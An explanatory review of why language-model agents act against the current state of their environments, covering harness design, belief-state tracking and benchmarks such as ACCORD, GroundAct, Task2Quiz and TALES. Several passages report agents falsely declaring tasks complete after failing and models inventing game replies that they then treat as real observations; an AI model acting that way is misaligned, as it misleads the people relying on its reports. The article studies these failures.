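# Grounding failures in language-model agents: why broad knowledge does not ensure good action in changing environments

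## What grounding means for an agent

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue or answer the text it receives. An *agent* is a language model that repeatedly receives observations from an environment and chooses actions in it. The environment may be a folder of computer code, an online shop, a text game or a simulated kitchen. Training gives the model *world knowledge*, which is general facts and rules, such as that shops run out of stock and pans burn on a high flame. It cannot supply the facts about a particular shop or pan at the moment the agent acts. These facts are part of the *environment state*, which is everything true of the environment at a given moment, whether or not the agent can see it.

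An agent is grounded to the extent that its actions fit the current state of its environment. A *grounding gap* is a mismatch between an action and the state that should have determined it. For example, an agent might order an item that sold out an hour ago, or edit a file that a colleague has replaced since the agent last read it. A model can make such errors even if it answers every general question about shops or files correctly, so more general knowledge would not by itself prevent them.

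### The agent loop

Agents work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex CLI, OpenAI's program for writing software on a user's own machine. The user sets a task, such as adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The software around the model, called the *harness*, builds a prompt from the task, standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call and a short description of the local environment, including the current folder. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final message.

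The same cycle occurs in any environment. The model chooses each action based on its *context*, which contains the task, its past actions and its past *observations*. An observation is the part of the state, or the signal about the state, that the agent receives after an action. The environment may then move to a new state, and a new observation enters the context before the model chooses again. Printing the README is a *probe*, an action that obtains information without changing the environment. Saving a new version of the file is a *write action*, which changes the state.

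Each observation in the context describes the state at the moment it was made. If another program changes the README after the agent has printed it, the old version stays in the context, and nothing in the basic loop marks it as outdated. Codex produces a mild case of this by design. When the working folder changes mid-conversation, the harness appends a message naming the new folder and leaves the earlier message in place, because editing earlier text would discard computation the provider could reuse. The context then names two working folders, and the model has to go by the later one.

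An agent's history can also become too long for the model's context window. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Codex therefore replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a certain threshold, a step called compaction. If the shorter version leaves out a fact about the environment, the agent has to check the environment again or do without that fact.

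### Partial observability

Real agents see only part of the state of their environment at each step, a condition called partial observability. They therefore need memory, which an agent that saw the whole state at every step could do without. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gave the classic account of this problem for artificial intelligence. Its opening example is a robot in a large office building, where the robot's movements sometimes fail and corridor junctions can look alike. If the robot responded only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every place that looked the same.

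Their formal model, the partially observable Markov decision process, consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a reward function *R*, a set of possible observations Ω and two probability functions. *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) is the probability of observing *o* after action *a* has led to *s*′. The agent never receives *s* itself. It keeps a belief state *b*, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and updates it after each action and observation:

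*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) × Σ*ₛ* *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, *O* weights that probability by how likely the agent's observation is in that state, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues work this through for a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way. If a wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three ordinary squares. It moves east and does not see the goal, so the probabilities for the four squares become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It moves east again and still does not see the goal, and they become 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. After making the same observation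 twice, the agent has good reason to think that it is at the east end and should turn round, a conclusion that neither observation alone would have supported.

The model also explains why an agent should sometimes act just to gain information. The robot may do better to look for a landmark or read a sign than to head for its most likely goal. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, in general, every action both changes the world and yields information. For example, stopping to ask for directions takes time, and driving into a dead end reveals that the road goes no further.

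Some agent designs separate a state estimator, which maintains the belief state, from a policy, which uses the belief state to choose an action. A basic language-model agent lacks this division. Its context contains the raw history, and the same model has to work out the present state from that history and decide what to do. A wrong action can come from a fault in either job, and the action alone is not enough to determine which.

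### What the harness contributes

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, put the construction of an agent into an equation: agentic LLM = LLM + harness. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, define the harness as the software layer between a model and its environment. Their definition leaves out the model's weights and training data on one side and the environment itself on the other, for instance the code that a coding agent modifies. For grounding, the main functions are among those that *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists: the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores state and how observations come back.

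An agent harness is easily confused with an evaluation harness, an older meaning of the word, which runs a system against a set of test tasks and scores the results. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) stresses that an agent harness operates during the task. De Macedo gives four conditions that are necessary and jointly sufficient: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; a tool interface to the environment; active management of the context; and at least one control mechanism that does not depend on the model following instructions. The control mechanism is needed because of a familiar failure, in which an agent meets an obstacle and falsely reports success. The loop alone would accept that report, since it ends when the model writes a closing message, so something else has to check the real state.

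The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of mobile software tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in a harness called OpenCode and 12% in Cursor. The test had only 50 tasks, so the difference is one success against six, and it did not hold computing effort equal. A comparison on 169 programming tasks gives firmer evidence. With the model held fixed, one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. Scores and grounding gaps are therefore properties of a model and a harness together. If a harness cuts off the end of a long error message, for example, the model may fail to respond to a fault described in the missing text.

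A model and its harness are not entirely separate. Gertler and colleagues note that developers now train models further with particular harnesses, so a model can depend on the harness it trained with.

### Functional grounding

An agent needs general knowledge about the world, knowledge of its present state, and the ability to use both to choose an action. It can have some of these without the others. For example, an agent may know that hot oil can catch fire but not that the stove is on. It may also know both and still keep setting the table instead of turning the stove off.

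*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac et al., 2023) defines *functional grounding* as the alignment of a system's internal processing of symbols with the dynamics and structure of an external environment, so that the system can use this processing to model, predict and control what happens there. Functional grounding concerns whether processing symbols leads to suitable predictions and actions, whereas Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) asked how symbols can have meaning of their own, beyond what people read into them.

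Carta and colleagues define functional grounding relative to a particular environment, which may be the physical world or a simulation with different rules. A model can therefore be grounded in one environment but not in another. For example, a model whose predictions hold in an ordinary kitchen may fail in a game where water burns. Functional grounding is a property of the system's processing, while a grounding gap shows in a single action. A poorly grounded agent can pick the right action by luck, and a well-grounded one can pick the wrong action because its harness left out an observation.

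Carta and colleagues give three reasons why a model with so much world knowledge can lack functional grounding. Training to predict the next word does not directly reward solving problems in an environment. A model that only reads cannot intervene in the world to find out what causes what. It also cannot learn from data that its own actions produce. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) report that some researchers similarly trace some weaknesses of these models to passive learning from text, without feedback from experience.

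These reasons apply to a model trained on text alone, and they carry less weight for models that developers have since trained on tasks inside environments. Carta and colleagues themselves later trained a small model by trial and error in a text-based world. An agent trained this way must still check the current state each time, because practice in kitchens doesn't reveal whether a particular hob is on now.

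### An early test with a text game

Tsai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of the problem in *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* They had ChatGPT play *Zork I*, a text adventure in which the player types commands to explore an underground empire and collect treasure. A person gave ChatGPT each message from the game with a list of valid actions, then entered its choice. ChatGPT already knew about the game and, when asked, described it as one of collecting treasures and solving puzzles. They nevertheless concluded in the abstract that ChatGPT "may fail to leverage the world knowledge that it already has".

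Tsai and colleagues gave ChatGPT the first 70 steps of a correct game walkthrough and asked at each step what the player's next goal should be. It gave a good answer at only 17 steps. Mostly it named the next small action, and right after the player climbed down a cliff, it proposed climbing back up. They also asked where a given move would lead. ChatGPT was right 75% of the time for single moves that had occurred in the walkthrough, but only 29% of the time for the same paths in reverse. They took this as evidence that it had memorised the text and had not learned a *world model*, a representation that predicts how the environment will respond to actions.

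When ChatGPT played the game, it scored 10 points, about the same as an older program that followed hand-written rules of thumb. It reached 15 when the person also reminded it of its previous action and current score. With stronger human hints it reached 35, or 40 with both hints and reminders. The reminders repeated recent history but added no knowledge about treasure or caves, so some of the low score came from the set-up rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge. This was a case study of one game with one model, and the help varied from moment to moment, so the scores are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

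Researchers have since tested far stronger models, with mixed results. *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) reports that none of its models, including Claude Opus 4.5, scored above about 75 of the 350 points in *Zork I*, even with the full conversation in context. By the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 could finish a small custom-made adventure in 76 turns, using a harness that kept a map and a running list of hypotheses, according to the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*. Perfect play takes 48 turns. The games and harnesses differ too much for these results to show a trend.

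### Five steps from information to action

An agent may score poorly in *Zork* because it did not look, forgot what it saw, chased a pointless goal or relied on a wrong map. Breaking a well-grounded action into steps helps separate these causes. The agent must get the relevant information, use it, rank the problems it faces, correct any mistaken assumptions, and act.

An invented example shows how the steps combine. A user asks a household agent to set the table for four. While it fetches plates, a pan on the hob begins to overheat. The agent wrote in its notes that it had switched the hob off earlier, but it had turned the wrong knob. The probabilities below are also invented, and each assumes that every earlier step succeeded.

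| Step | What it requires in the kitchen | Chance of success at this step | Chance of success so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the information | Check the hob's temperature sensor | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Use it | Take the high reading into account in the next decision | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Rank the problems | Put the pan ahead of the table | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Revise the assumption | Drop the belief that the hob is off | 0.9 | 0.45 |
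| Act | Turn the correct knob | 0.8 | 0.36 |

The product 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 is about 0.36, so the pan goes on overheating almost two times in three even though no single step looks bad. Raising the weakest figure from 0.7 to 0.9 would lift the overall success rate only to 47%. With 0.95 at every step, the agent would still fail nearly a quarter of the time. Failure at the last step, where the agent holds or states the right belief but does something else, is called the *knowing-doing gap*.

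The arithmetic assumes that an agent takes the steps in a fixed order and goes through the loop only once. In practice, the order can vary, since doubt about an assumption may prompt the agent to check the sensor. Agents also get more than one pass. If passes were independent, two would raise the chance of success to about 59%, but they seldom are, because earlier errors persist and the situation changes. By the second pass, the false note about the hob is still in the agent's context and the pan is hotter.

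The total also doesn't show where an agent fails. An agent that checks the sensor only 36% of the time and does everything else perfectly would get the same score as the agent in the table. Checking more often would fix the first agent's problem, but it would do little for an agent that reads the sensor and then goes back to the forks.

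## Information never gathered and information overlooked

An agent that is about to change its environment may lack a fact it needs, or it may have the fact in its context and act against it. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian et al., 2026) illustrates the first problem with a shopping assistant. A user asks the agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already holds three other items from earlier browsing. If the agent places the order straight away, it buys those as well. The instruction does not mention them, but the agent could have found them by checking the cart before ordering.

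### Missing and overlooked facts

Jiang and colleagues call a context *action-ready* for a write action if two conditions hold. The context must show whether the environment allows the action, which values it needs and which constraints apply, and the action must agree with that information. They call a gap *incomplete* if the required information never entered the context, and *overlooked* if the information is there but the action contradicts it.

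This standard is stricter than requiring the action to fit the state of the environment. An agent that orders the whole cart without checking what is in it fails the standard, even if the cart happens to hold only the right items.

A probe can supply a missing fact. For an overlooked one, the agent needs a reminder at the moment it acts.

### Failed runs on two benchmarks

To see how often each failure occurs, Jiang and colleagues randomly sampled 30 failed runs from each of two benchmarks, ALFWorld and AppWorld. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, such as cleaning an apple and putting it on a desk. In AppWorld, an agent writes short Python snippets to operate nine simulated everyday apps, including email, a calendar and a shop. The runs used GPT-5-mini in a ReAct loop, a common design in which the model writes some reasoning before each action.

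| Main cause of failure | ALFWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Information missing | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 11 of 30 (36.7%) |
| Information overlooked | 20 of 30 (66.7%) | 10 of 30 (33.3%) |
| Other | 2 of 30 (6.7%) | 9 of 30 (30.0%) |

The runs with missing information followed two patterns. Sometimes the agent found a note or document and wrote code to process it without opening it, assuming its format. In other runs it used only the functions it already knew. For instance, when asked to delete a payment card across several apps, the agent deleted it in one and never checked whether the others stored it too. Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents overlook facts because they lie many steps back in the context or in the middle of a long response full of irrelevant fields.

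The percentages are rough because there were so few runs. The 95% confidence interval for the share of overlooked information in AppWorld is about 19% to 51%, so the difference between 11 runs and 10 is not meaningful. The ALFWorld figure of 66.7% has an interval of about 49% to 81%, which suggests that overlooking was common there but doesn't establish a precise share. Both samples also come from one model in one harness.

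The method of annotation matters more than the sample size. For AppWorld, another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each run along with the benchmark's report of what had gone wrong, and picked a primary cause from seven classes. The nine "other" runs fell into the four classes for faulty reasoning, misuse of a function, misreading the task and giving up. For ALFWorld, a script searched the logs for fixed phrases. It counted information as missing if the agent never saw the target object, or saw only one when the task needed two. It counted information as overlooked if the agent saw enough objects but did not pick one up, skipped a required step such as cleaning it, or failed to put it in the right place.

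An agent that knew where the apple was but wasted its remaining steps would therefore count as having overlooked something. Some of the 20 ALFWorld runs may actually be planning errors or cases of the knowing-doing gap. The AppWorld annotation is closer to the definition, and its result is more modest, with missing and overlooked information each accounting for about a third of failures.

### Checking each write action before it runs

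ACCORD is also the name of the remedy that Jiang and colleagues propose. It places a second model, the *grounding agent*, between the main agent's decision and the environment. In AppWorld it works as follows:

1. Before any task begins, the harness sorts the available functions into read-only calls and write actions. AppWorld's own documentation makes this automatic. Where an environment has no such documentation, a language model classifies each function from its description.
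2. When the main agent proposes a write action, the harness holds it back and passes the proposal, the task and the full history to the grounding agent. Declaring the task complete counts as a write action, so a false report of success has to pass the same check.
3. The grounding agent searches the history for facts that bear on this particular action, which deals with overlooked information.
4. For anything the history leaves open, it probes the environment with read-only calls, which deals with missing information. The harness blocks any attempt to write.
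5. The grounding agent approves or rejects the action. After an approval, the action runs. After a rejection, the harness removes the proposal and adds the conflicting evidence to the main agent's history, and the main agent proposes again. There is a limit on rejections, and a grounding agent that cannot settle the matter approves by default.

In one worked example from the grounding agent's instructions, Christopher has texted the user to ask for film recommendations, and the main agent is about to reply with *Fight Club* and *The Social Network*, taken from the user's notes. The grounding agent opens Christopher's message and finds that he wanted films by David Fincher. It then opens the note, sees that Fincher directed both, and approves the reply.

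The grounding agent is allowed to give the main agent only evidence, or tell it which calls would produce that evidence, and not its own opinion of the plan. Jiang and colleagues want the main agent to correct itself using evidence from the environment, because a second model's beliefs about an unfamiliar environment may be as wrong as the first's.

In ALFWorld, the grounding agent writes a short report before each action instead of giving a verdict. The report is a simple form of explicit world state that lists where the agent is, what it is carrying, which objects it has seen and which places it has not visited. The main agent then chooses its action again.

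ACCORD also changes the main agent's standing instructions, directing it to inspect actual content before writing code that depends on it and to survey the environment before starting. In AppWorld, the survey means reading the function list of every app, including those that seem irrelevant.

### Gains and costs

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with ReAct alone and with ACCORD. Tasks in AppWorld's challenge split are longer and involve more apps than those in the normal split.

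| Model | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63.7 → 78.0 | 42.0 → 62.6 | 70.6 → 78.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1 → 92.3 | 73.4 → 84.2 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4 → 81.5 | 63.1 → 69.8 | 80.7 → 88.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | not tested | not tested | 33.0 → 40.4 |

The largest gain was 20.6 points, or about 86 of 417 tasks, for GPT-5-mini on the challenge split. In ALFWorld, all three models gained 7.4 points, or eight of 109 tasks. A gain that small could be luck in one model, but that is less likely when all three models show it.

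Asking a model to reconsider its actions made its performance worse. Jiang and colleagues adapted Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own output, so that GPT-5-mini reviewed each write action before carrying it out. Its score fell from 63.7% to 60.1% on the normal split, from 42.0% to 40.1% on the challenge split, and from 70.6% to 62.4% in ALFWorld. With this review step, the model often made a false assumption about the environment and then confidently rejected an action because of it. The review added no new information about the environment, so the model had no way to find the mistake.

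Jiang and colleagues also tested the parts of ACCORD separately, using GPT-5-mini on AppWorld:

| Set-up | Normal | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct alone | 63.7 | 42.0 |
| With the instruction to inspect content | 69.6 | 54.2 |
| With the instruction to explore first | 61.9 | not reported |
| With both instructions | 72.0 | 60.4 |
| Full ACCORD, with the grounding agent | 78.0 | 62.6 |

They describe the grounding agent as doing the grounding and the instructions as supporting it. Results on the normal split partly support this view, since the grounding agent added 6.0 of the 14.3 points. On the challenge split, it added only 2.2 of the 20.6 points, and the two instructions added the rest. Most of the headline gain therefore came from telling the agent to look before it acts, which any developer can do without building a second agent.

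The instruction to explore first lowered the score by 1.8 points when used alone. Jiang and colleagues explain that an agent exploring at the start does not yet know which write actions it will need, and that what it finds may be far back in the context by the time it matters. This fits their account of overlooked information, though the drop is small.

ACCORD's extra checking requires more read calls. By its tenth write action on the normal split, GPT-5-mini had made an average of 24.3 read calls with ReAct and 40.2 with ACCORD. By the fifteenth on the challenge split, the averages were 122.7 and 203.2. ACCORD's figure was about 1.65 times ReAct's in both cases. Every write action also requires at least one additional model call, which uses more tokens. The extra checking is worthwhile if a mistaken action could send money or delete email, but less so if the agent can easily undo its mistakes.

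### Constraints the instruction leaves out

*GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can infer what an action requires when the instruction does not mention it. In the opening example, an agent must clear a workbench that holds a coffee mug, a 50 kg cable spool and a coffee stain. The agent can lift the mug, but the spool exceeds its load limit and the stain needs a wiping tool. A strong model fetches a cloth and recruits a partner to lift the spool. A weak one tries to lift the spool alone, tries again after an explicit error message, and then declares the task done.

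Wang and colleagues divide the required ability into three parts. *Attribute reasoning* means comparing properties such as weight or temperature to find the right object. *Tool reasoning* means noticing that an action is unavailable and getting the tool that makes it possible. In their simulator, picking up a cloth adds "clean" to the agent's list of actions, and putting the cloth down removes it. *Coordination reasoning* means comparing a task's demands with what one agent can do, and bringing in a second agent when one can't meet them.

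The benchmark has 16,592 tasks in 1,500 scenes, mostly laboratories, offices and industrial sites. The tasks are entirely in text, so a failure cannot come from misreading an image. Agents must explore to find objects and learn their properties. In tasks for two agents, a single model controls both, which rules out failures of communication between them. Wang and colleagues tested 15 models on 2,800 scenarios with three runs each. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by each of four of these models.

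| Task type | Example | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Place the red cup on the kitchen table | 95.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 89.7 |
| Explicit collaboration | Agents A and B cooperate to move the heavy table | 92.5 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 56.0 |
| Tool use | Clean the dirty table | 89.9 | 80.0 | 85.8 | 56.4 |
| Attribute reasoning | Move the heaviest box to storage | 55.7 | 77.8 | 41.9 | 57.4 |
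| Implicit collaboration | Move the piano to the music room | 91.0 | 77.5 | 84.5 | 65.4 |
| Compound reasoning | Clean the heaviest table | 79.4 | 69.2 | 70.6 | 66.7 |
| Compound collaboration | Cooperatively repair the broken television | 53.0 | 32.0 | 48.5 | 28.6 |

Wang and colleagues summarise their results as a fall in success rates from 85–96% when the instruction fully specifies the action to 29–53% when success depends on facts it leaves out. The lower range comes only from compound collaboration tasks, so the summary overstates the effect of leaving facts out. Claude Opus 4.6 did almost as well when it had to discover that it needed a partner (91.0%) as when it was instructed to cooperate (92.5%). It was weaker at comparing properties and at combining several demands in one task.

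Models with similar overall averages can differ widely on individual task types. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 average 74.7% and 73.9% over the seven task types, but GPT-4o leads by 35.9 points on attribute reasoning and trails by 7.0 on implicit collaboration. Across 12 of the stronger models, scores on attribute reasoning had almost no correlation with scores on tool use or either basic form of collaboration. Twelve models is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that an agent can be good at noticing what it cannot do alone and still choose the wrong object when the choice depends on attributes.

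In two runs, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, overlooked information it had been given. In one task, it was asked to find the heaviest black item in a rack of audio equipment. It could see the colour and weight of all three candidates at every turn, but it took a silver 3 kg preamplifier instead of the correct item, a black 4 kg compressor. In the other task, it had to move a 100 kg machine with two agents that could each carry 9 kg. It tried to lift the machine with one agent and received a message giving both weights. It repeated the attempt, got the same message, and soon declared the task finished.

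Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the second task by having both agents lift together. The simulator allowed this even though their combined limit is only 18 kg. A model had to follow the simulator's rule for cooperation instead of ordinary physics to succeed, so scores on implicit collaboration partly measure how well a model adapts to the rules of an artificial environment.

### When more information helps and when it hurts

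If agents failed only because they lacked information, showing them everything should improve their results. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving models the complete *environment graph*, a structured list of every room, object and agent with its properties and position, so the models no longer had to explore.

Qwen2.5-72B's score on tool use rose from 56.4% to 84.0%, but its score on implicit collaboration fell from 65.4% to 42.5%. Both effects appeared at every model size tested, and DeepSeek-V3 also lost 9.0 points on implicit collaboration. Results on attribute reasoning were mixed.

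Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to what each task demands. In a tool task, the hard part is often finding the tool. An agent told to clean a table knows it needs something like a cloth, and the graph gives the cloth's location. Implicit collaboration requires comparing an object's weight with one agent's load limit. The scenes average about 43 objects, so the full graph also contains hundreds of properties irrelevant to the task. An agent that explores for itself encounters fewer irrelevant properties and usually finds the relevant ones near the object it is about to lift.

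In Jiang and colleagues' terms, the graph supplies missing information but makes facts easier to overlook. The scores are firm evidence that the same information can help on one task and harm on another, but the explanation is less certain. A direct test would keep the two relevant numbers visible and vary only the amount of irrelevant material around them.

### Imitating successful runs

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to imitate the larger Qwen2.5-72B. They used 1,942 of the larger model's best runs, split into 20,346 pairs of instruction and action. None of the scenes in these runs appeared in the test.

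| Task type | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 0.6 | 76.3 |
| Tool use | 1.8 | 45.0 |
| Attribute reasoning | 0.6 | 33.5 |
| Explicit collaboration | 8.5 | 22.5 |
| Implicit collaboration | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Compound collaboration | 0.5 | 1.0 |

They conclude that imitation taught the model how to carry out actions but not how to recognise when a task needs a second agent. But even when the instruction said outright that two agents should cooperate, the trained model succeeded only 22.5% of the time, so it often could not carry out joint work. Failure to recognise the need for a partner can explain the gap between 22.5% and 5.5%, but not why both rates are low.

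The training data may have added another difficulty. The larger model had complete access to the environment when it produced its runs, but the small model had to explore during the test. Runs from an agent with full information contain few examples of searching for something not yet found.

### Testing what an agent knows

In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used a method called Task2Quiz to measure agents' knowledge of their environment separately from their success at tasks. They generated 30 text games with rooms, containers, locked doors and keys. In each game, an agent first carried out tasks that together covered as much of the game as possible, then answered questions about the game from its record of what had happened. There were 1,967 questions in all.

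The questions covered where objects were, which rooms connected, the direction from one room to another, which key fitted which lock, and whether things were open, closed or locked. A program marked the answers against the game's data and checked whether the agent had had a chance to learn each fact. If the agent had never entered the kitchen, for example, the correct answer to a question about the kitchen was "non-answerable".

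| Model, with full history in context | Tasks completed (%) | Quiz answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.75 | 50.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.84 | 54.25 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.16 | 52.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.38 | 58.55 |

Qwen3-32B completed half as many tasks as GPT-5.1 but answered more questions correctly. GLM-4.6's task success was 100% in the smallest games and fell as the games grew larger, while its quiz score stayed fairly steady. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor measure of what an agent knows about its environment.

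The scoring rule weakens the comparison between models. An agent that explores little faces more questions to which "non-answerable" is the correct answer, and Liu and colleagues found that models often got questions about directions and connections right in this way. Qwen3-32B had its largest leads over GPT-5.1 on these two types of question, 13 and 18 points. On questions about the location of objects, where agents had usually seen the evidence, the two models were within a point of each other. Qwen3-32B may therefore owe part of its lead to having seen less. The main conclusion depends only on the weaker finding that GPT-5.1 could complete over two-thirds of the tasks while getting half the questions wrong.

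Most models did worst on questions about hidden properties. An agent can learn that a box is locked only by trying to open it, and agents that aim to finish quickly have little reason to try. Liu and colleagues conclude that lack of exploration is the main bottleneck. Their scores do not establish this, because agents were not penalized for not knowing facts they had never uncovered. Models did badly both on properties they had had the chance to discover, where they lost or misread the evidence, and on properties they had not, where they gave an answer instead of admitting that they did not know.

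Liu and colleagues also compared an agent that kept its whole history in context with agents that used one of three memory systems, which store selected or summarised information and retrieve it later. All three systems lowered task success for every model tested. GLM-4.6's success rate, for example, fell from 61.16% to between 39.29% and 51.34%, depending on the system. Quiz scores mostly fell too, although one system, A-MEM, raised Qwen3-32B's score from 58.55% to 60.29%. The systems probably hurt performance because summaries drop small facts that matter later, such as which key lay in which room.

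### Confusing past and present

The quiz asked about the initial state of each game, so it did not test whether agents keep up with changes. An agent may correctly remember that a wire lay on the workshop table and still mistakenly try to pick it up from the kitchen. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) detect such errors automatically in *TALES*, a collection of 122 text-adventure tasks, by replaying each run and comparing every object the agent refers to with the true state of the game at that moment. The collection has since been updated with models up to GPT-6 Astra.

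Cui and colleagues distinguish three errors. A *hallucination* is a reference to something that exists nowhere in the game and that no earlier message mentioned. A *stale reference* is a reference to something that appeared earlier but no longer exists. A *scope violation* is a reference to something that is still in a place the agent has visited and left. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw a red wire in a workshop, walked to the kitchen, heated some lead there and then tried to take the red wire. The description of the workshop was still in its context, and the model acted as if it described the kitchen.

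Stale references and scope violations are hard to classify as either missing or overlooked information. The context contains an observation that was correct when the agent made it, along with the agent's later actions that made it irrelevant. The agent has overlooked the consequences of those actions.

Better models make fewer such errors, but none avoids them entirely. Cui and colleagues count these errors together with cases where an agent keeps repeating a failed action. The ten best models on the whole collection averaged between 4.4 and 9.5 such errors and repetitions per game, compared with a median of 32 for all 76 model configurations. On Jericho, a set of 54 games written for human players, GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.1 in its first 100 steps and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 8.2.

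GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9% on Jericho after 100 steps and 66.9% after 500, compared with 95.8% for a prepared walkthrough. These scores overstate how well the model tracks an unfamiliar world, because Jericho's games are old and well documented. At the start of *Zork I*, a summary of the model's reasoning included "I know the classic walkthrough".

Losing track of an object's location may do less damage than failing to learn from an error message. Cui and colleagues gave seven models 300 steps on Jericho instead of 100 and looked for early signs of which models would benefit. Models that repeated failed actions more often in the easier games gained much less from the extra steps (a rank correlation of −0.82). Confusion about the current state was a weaker predictor (−0.39). An agent that tries to take a wire that isn't there usually loses one step and gets an error message that it can learn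 from.

The model itself can also add false information to the context. Claude models released after Claude Opus 4.6 often gave a command and then went on to write an imagined continuation of the game, including the game's replies, which they later treated as real observations. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.8, 478 of 1,100 responses contained such inventions, and the model's average peak score on matched games fell from 38.9% to 5.3%. Cui and colleagues solved the problem by changing the harness so that the model had to submit each command through a tool, a change that Claude Opus 5.5 no longer needs.

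## Misjudging which problem matters most

An agent can have complete, up-to-date facts about every problem in its environment and still work on the wrong one. The kitchen agent does this when it reads the high temperature and goes back to the forks. To rank problems, an agent has to estimate how much harm each will do, when the harm will come and how long the problem will take to fix. It can know that a problem exists without knowing any of these things, and each of them can change while it works on something else.

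### The cost of delay

In an invented example, an agent faces two problems and can work on only one at a time. Problem A takes one turn to fix and causes a loss of 5 units in every turn that begins with it unfixed. Problem B causes no loss at first, but it will cause a loss of 200 units at the end of turn two unless the agent immediately starts a two-turn repair.

| Order | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total cost |
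|---|---|---|---|---|
| B first | Start repairing B; A costs 5 | Finish repairing B; A costs 5 | Fix A; A costs 5 | 15 |
| A first | Fix A; A costs 5 | Too late to repair B; B costs 200 | Nothing left to save | 205 |

Only A is causing losses when the agent chooses, so an agent that goes by present losses starts with A and loses 190 units more than necessary. An agent that always starts with the bigger problem gets this case right but fails in others. Suppose B's deadline moves to the end of turn three, but neither problem becomes more serious. Starting with A is then better, because the agent can fix A in the first turn and B in the next two, losing 5 units in total. It would still lose 15 units if it started with B.

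The agent should compare the *cost of delay* for each problem, which is the extra loss from making it wait while the other is fixed. In the original example, this loss is 200 units if B waits one turn and 10 if A waits two. Suppose instead that both problems cause a steady loss per turn. A causes a loss of *a* per turn and takes *m* turns to fix, while B causes a loss of *b* per turn and takes *n* turns. Fixing A first adds a loss of *b* × *m* because B waits *m* turns, and fixing B first adds *a* × *n* because A waits *n* turns. A should therefore come first when *a* ÷ *m* is greater than *b* ÷ *n*. This rule doesn't hold when a problem has a deadline, because the whole loss comes at once. The agent then also has to track the slack, which is the time left before the deadline minus the time the repair takes. B has no slack in the first version of the example and one turn of slack in the second.

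Sometimes an unlikely problem should also be handled first. If B will occur only with probability *p*, starting with A leads to an average loss of 5 + 200*p*, while starting with B still leads to a loss of 15. B should therefore come first whenever *p* is above 5%.

An agent can compare two problems correctly and still choose the wrong one because it relied on a false figure. If it believed B's repair took one turn, it would expect to lose 5 units by starting with A and 10 by starting with B, so it would choose A. An observer who saw only that choice and the loss of 205 units could not tell this agent from one that had the right figures and ignored them.

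### Early tests with hazards and battles

The HAZARD challenge of 2024 simulated this kind of choice. An agent had to rescue objects while a fire spread, a flood rose or a strong wind carried things away. The nearest object, the most valuable one and the one the fire will reach first may all be different, and the best choice can change as the fire moves. An agent can also score low for other reasons, such as taking a slow route to the right object.

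A year earlier, Wang and Zhong (2023), in *LLM-SAP*, had tested planning for static hazards. They asked models to plan a response to written descriptions of 24 dangerous scenes in the home. In one of their illustrations, a child reaches for a hot pot, and a robot that stops the child abruptly may cause a fright. All three models tested planned better when prompted to consider everyone's needs and how the scene might develop. GPT-4's ranking score went from 2.04 to 1.21, where 1 is best. The models could evidently look further ahead than they did by default. The scenes did not change during planning, so the study doesn't show whether the models would have kept their priorities right as events unfolded.

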